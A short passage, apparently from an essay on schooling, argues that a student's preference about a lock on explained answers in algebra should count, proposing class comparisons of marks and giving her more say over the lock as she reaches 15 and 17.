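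Her view should count from the start, and the school can easily find out what it is. After the next algebra test, it could show her class their marks alongside those of a class that was given explained answers, and ask which arrangement they want for the next unit. If she says at 15 that the questions waste her time, and can show that she factorises without help, her teacher should lift the lock for her. By the time she is 17, the school should ask her permission before putting it back.
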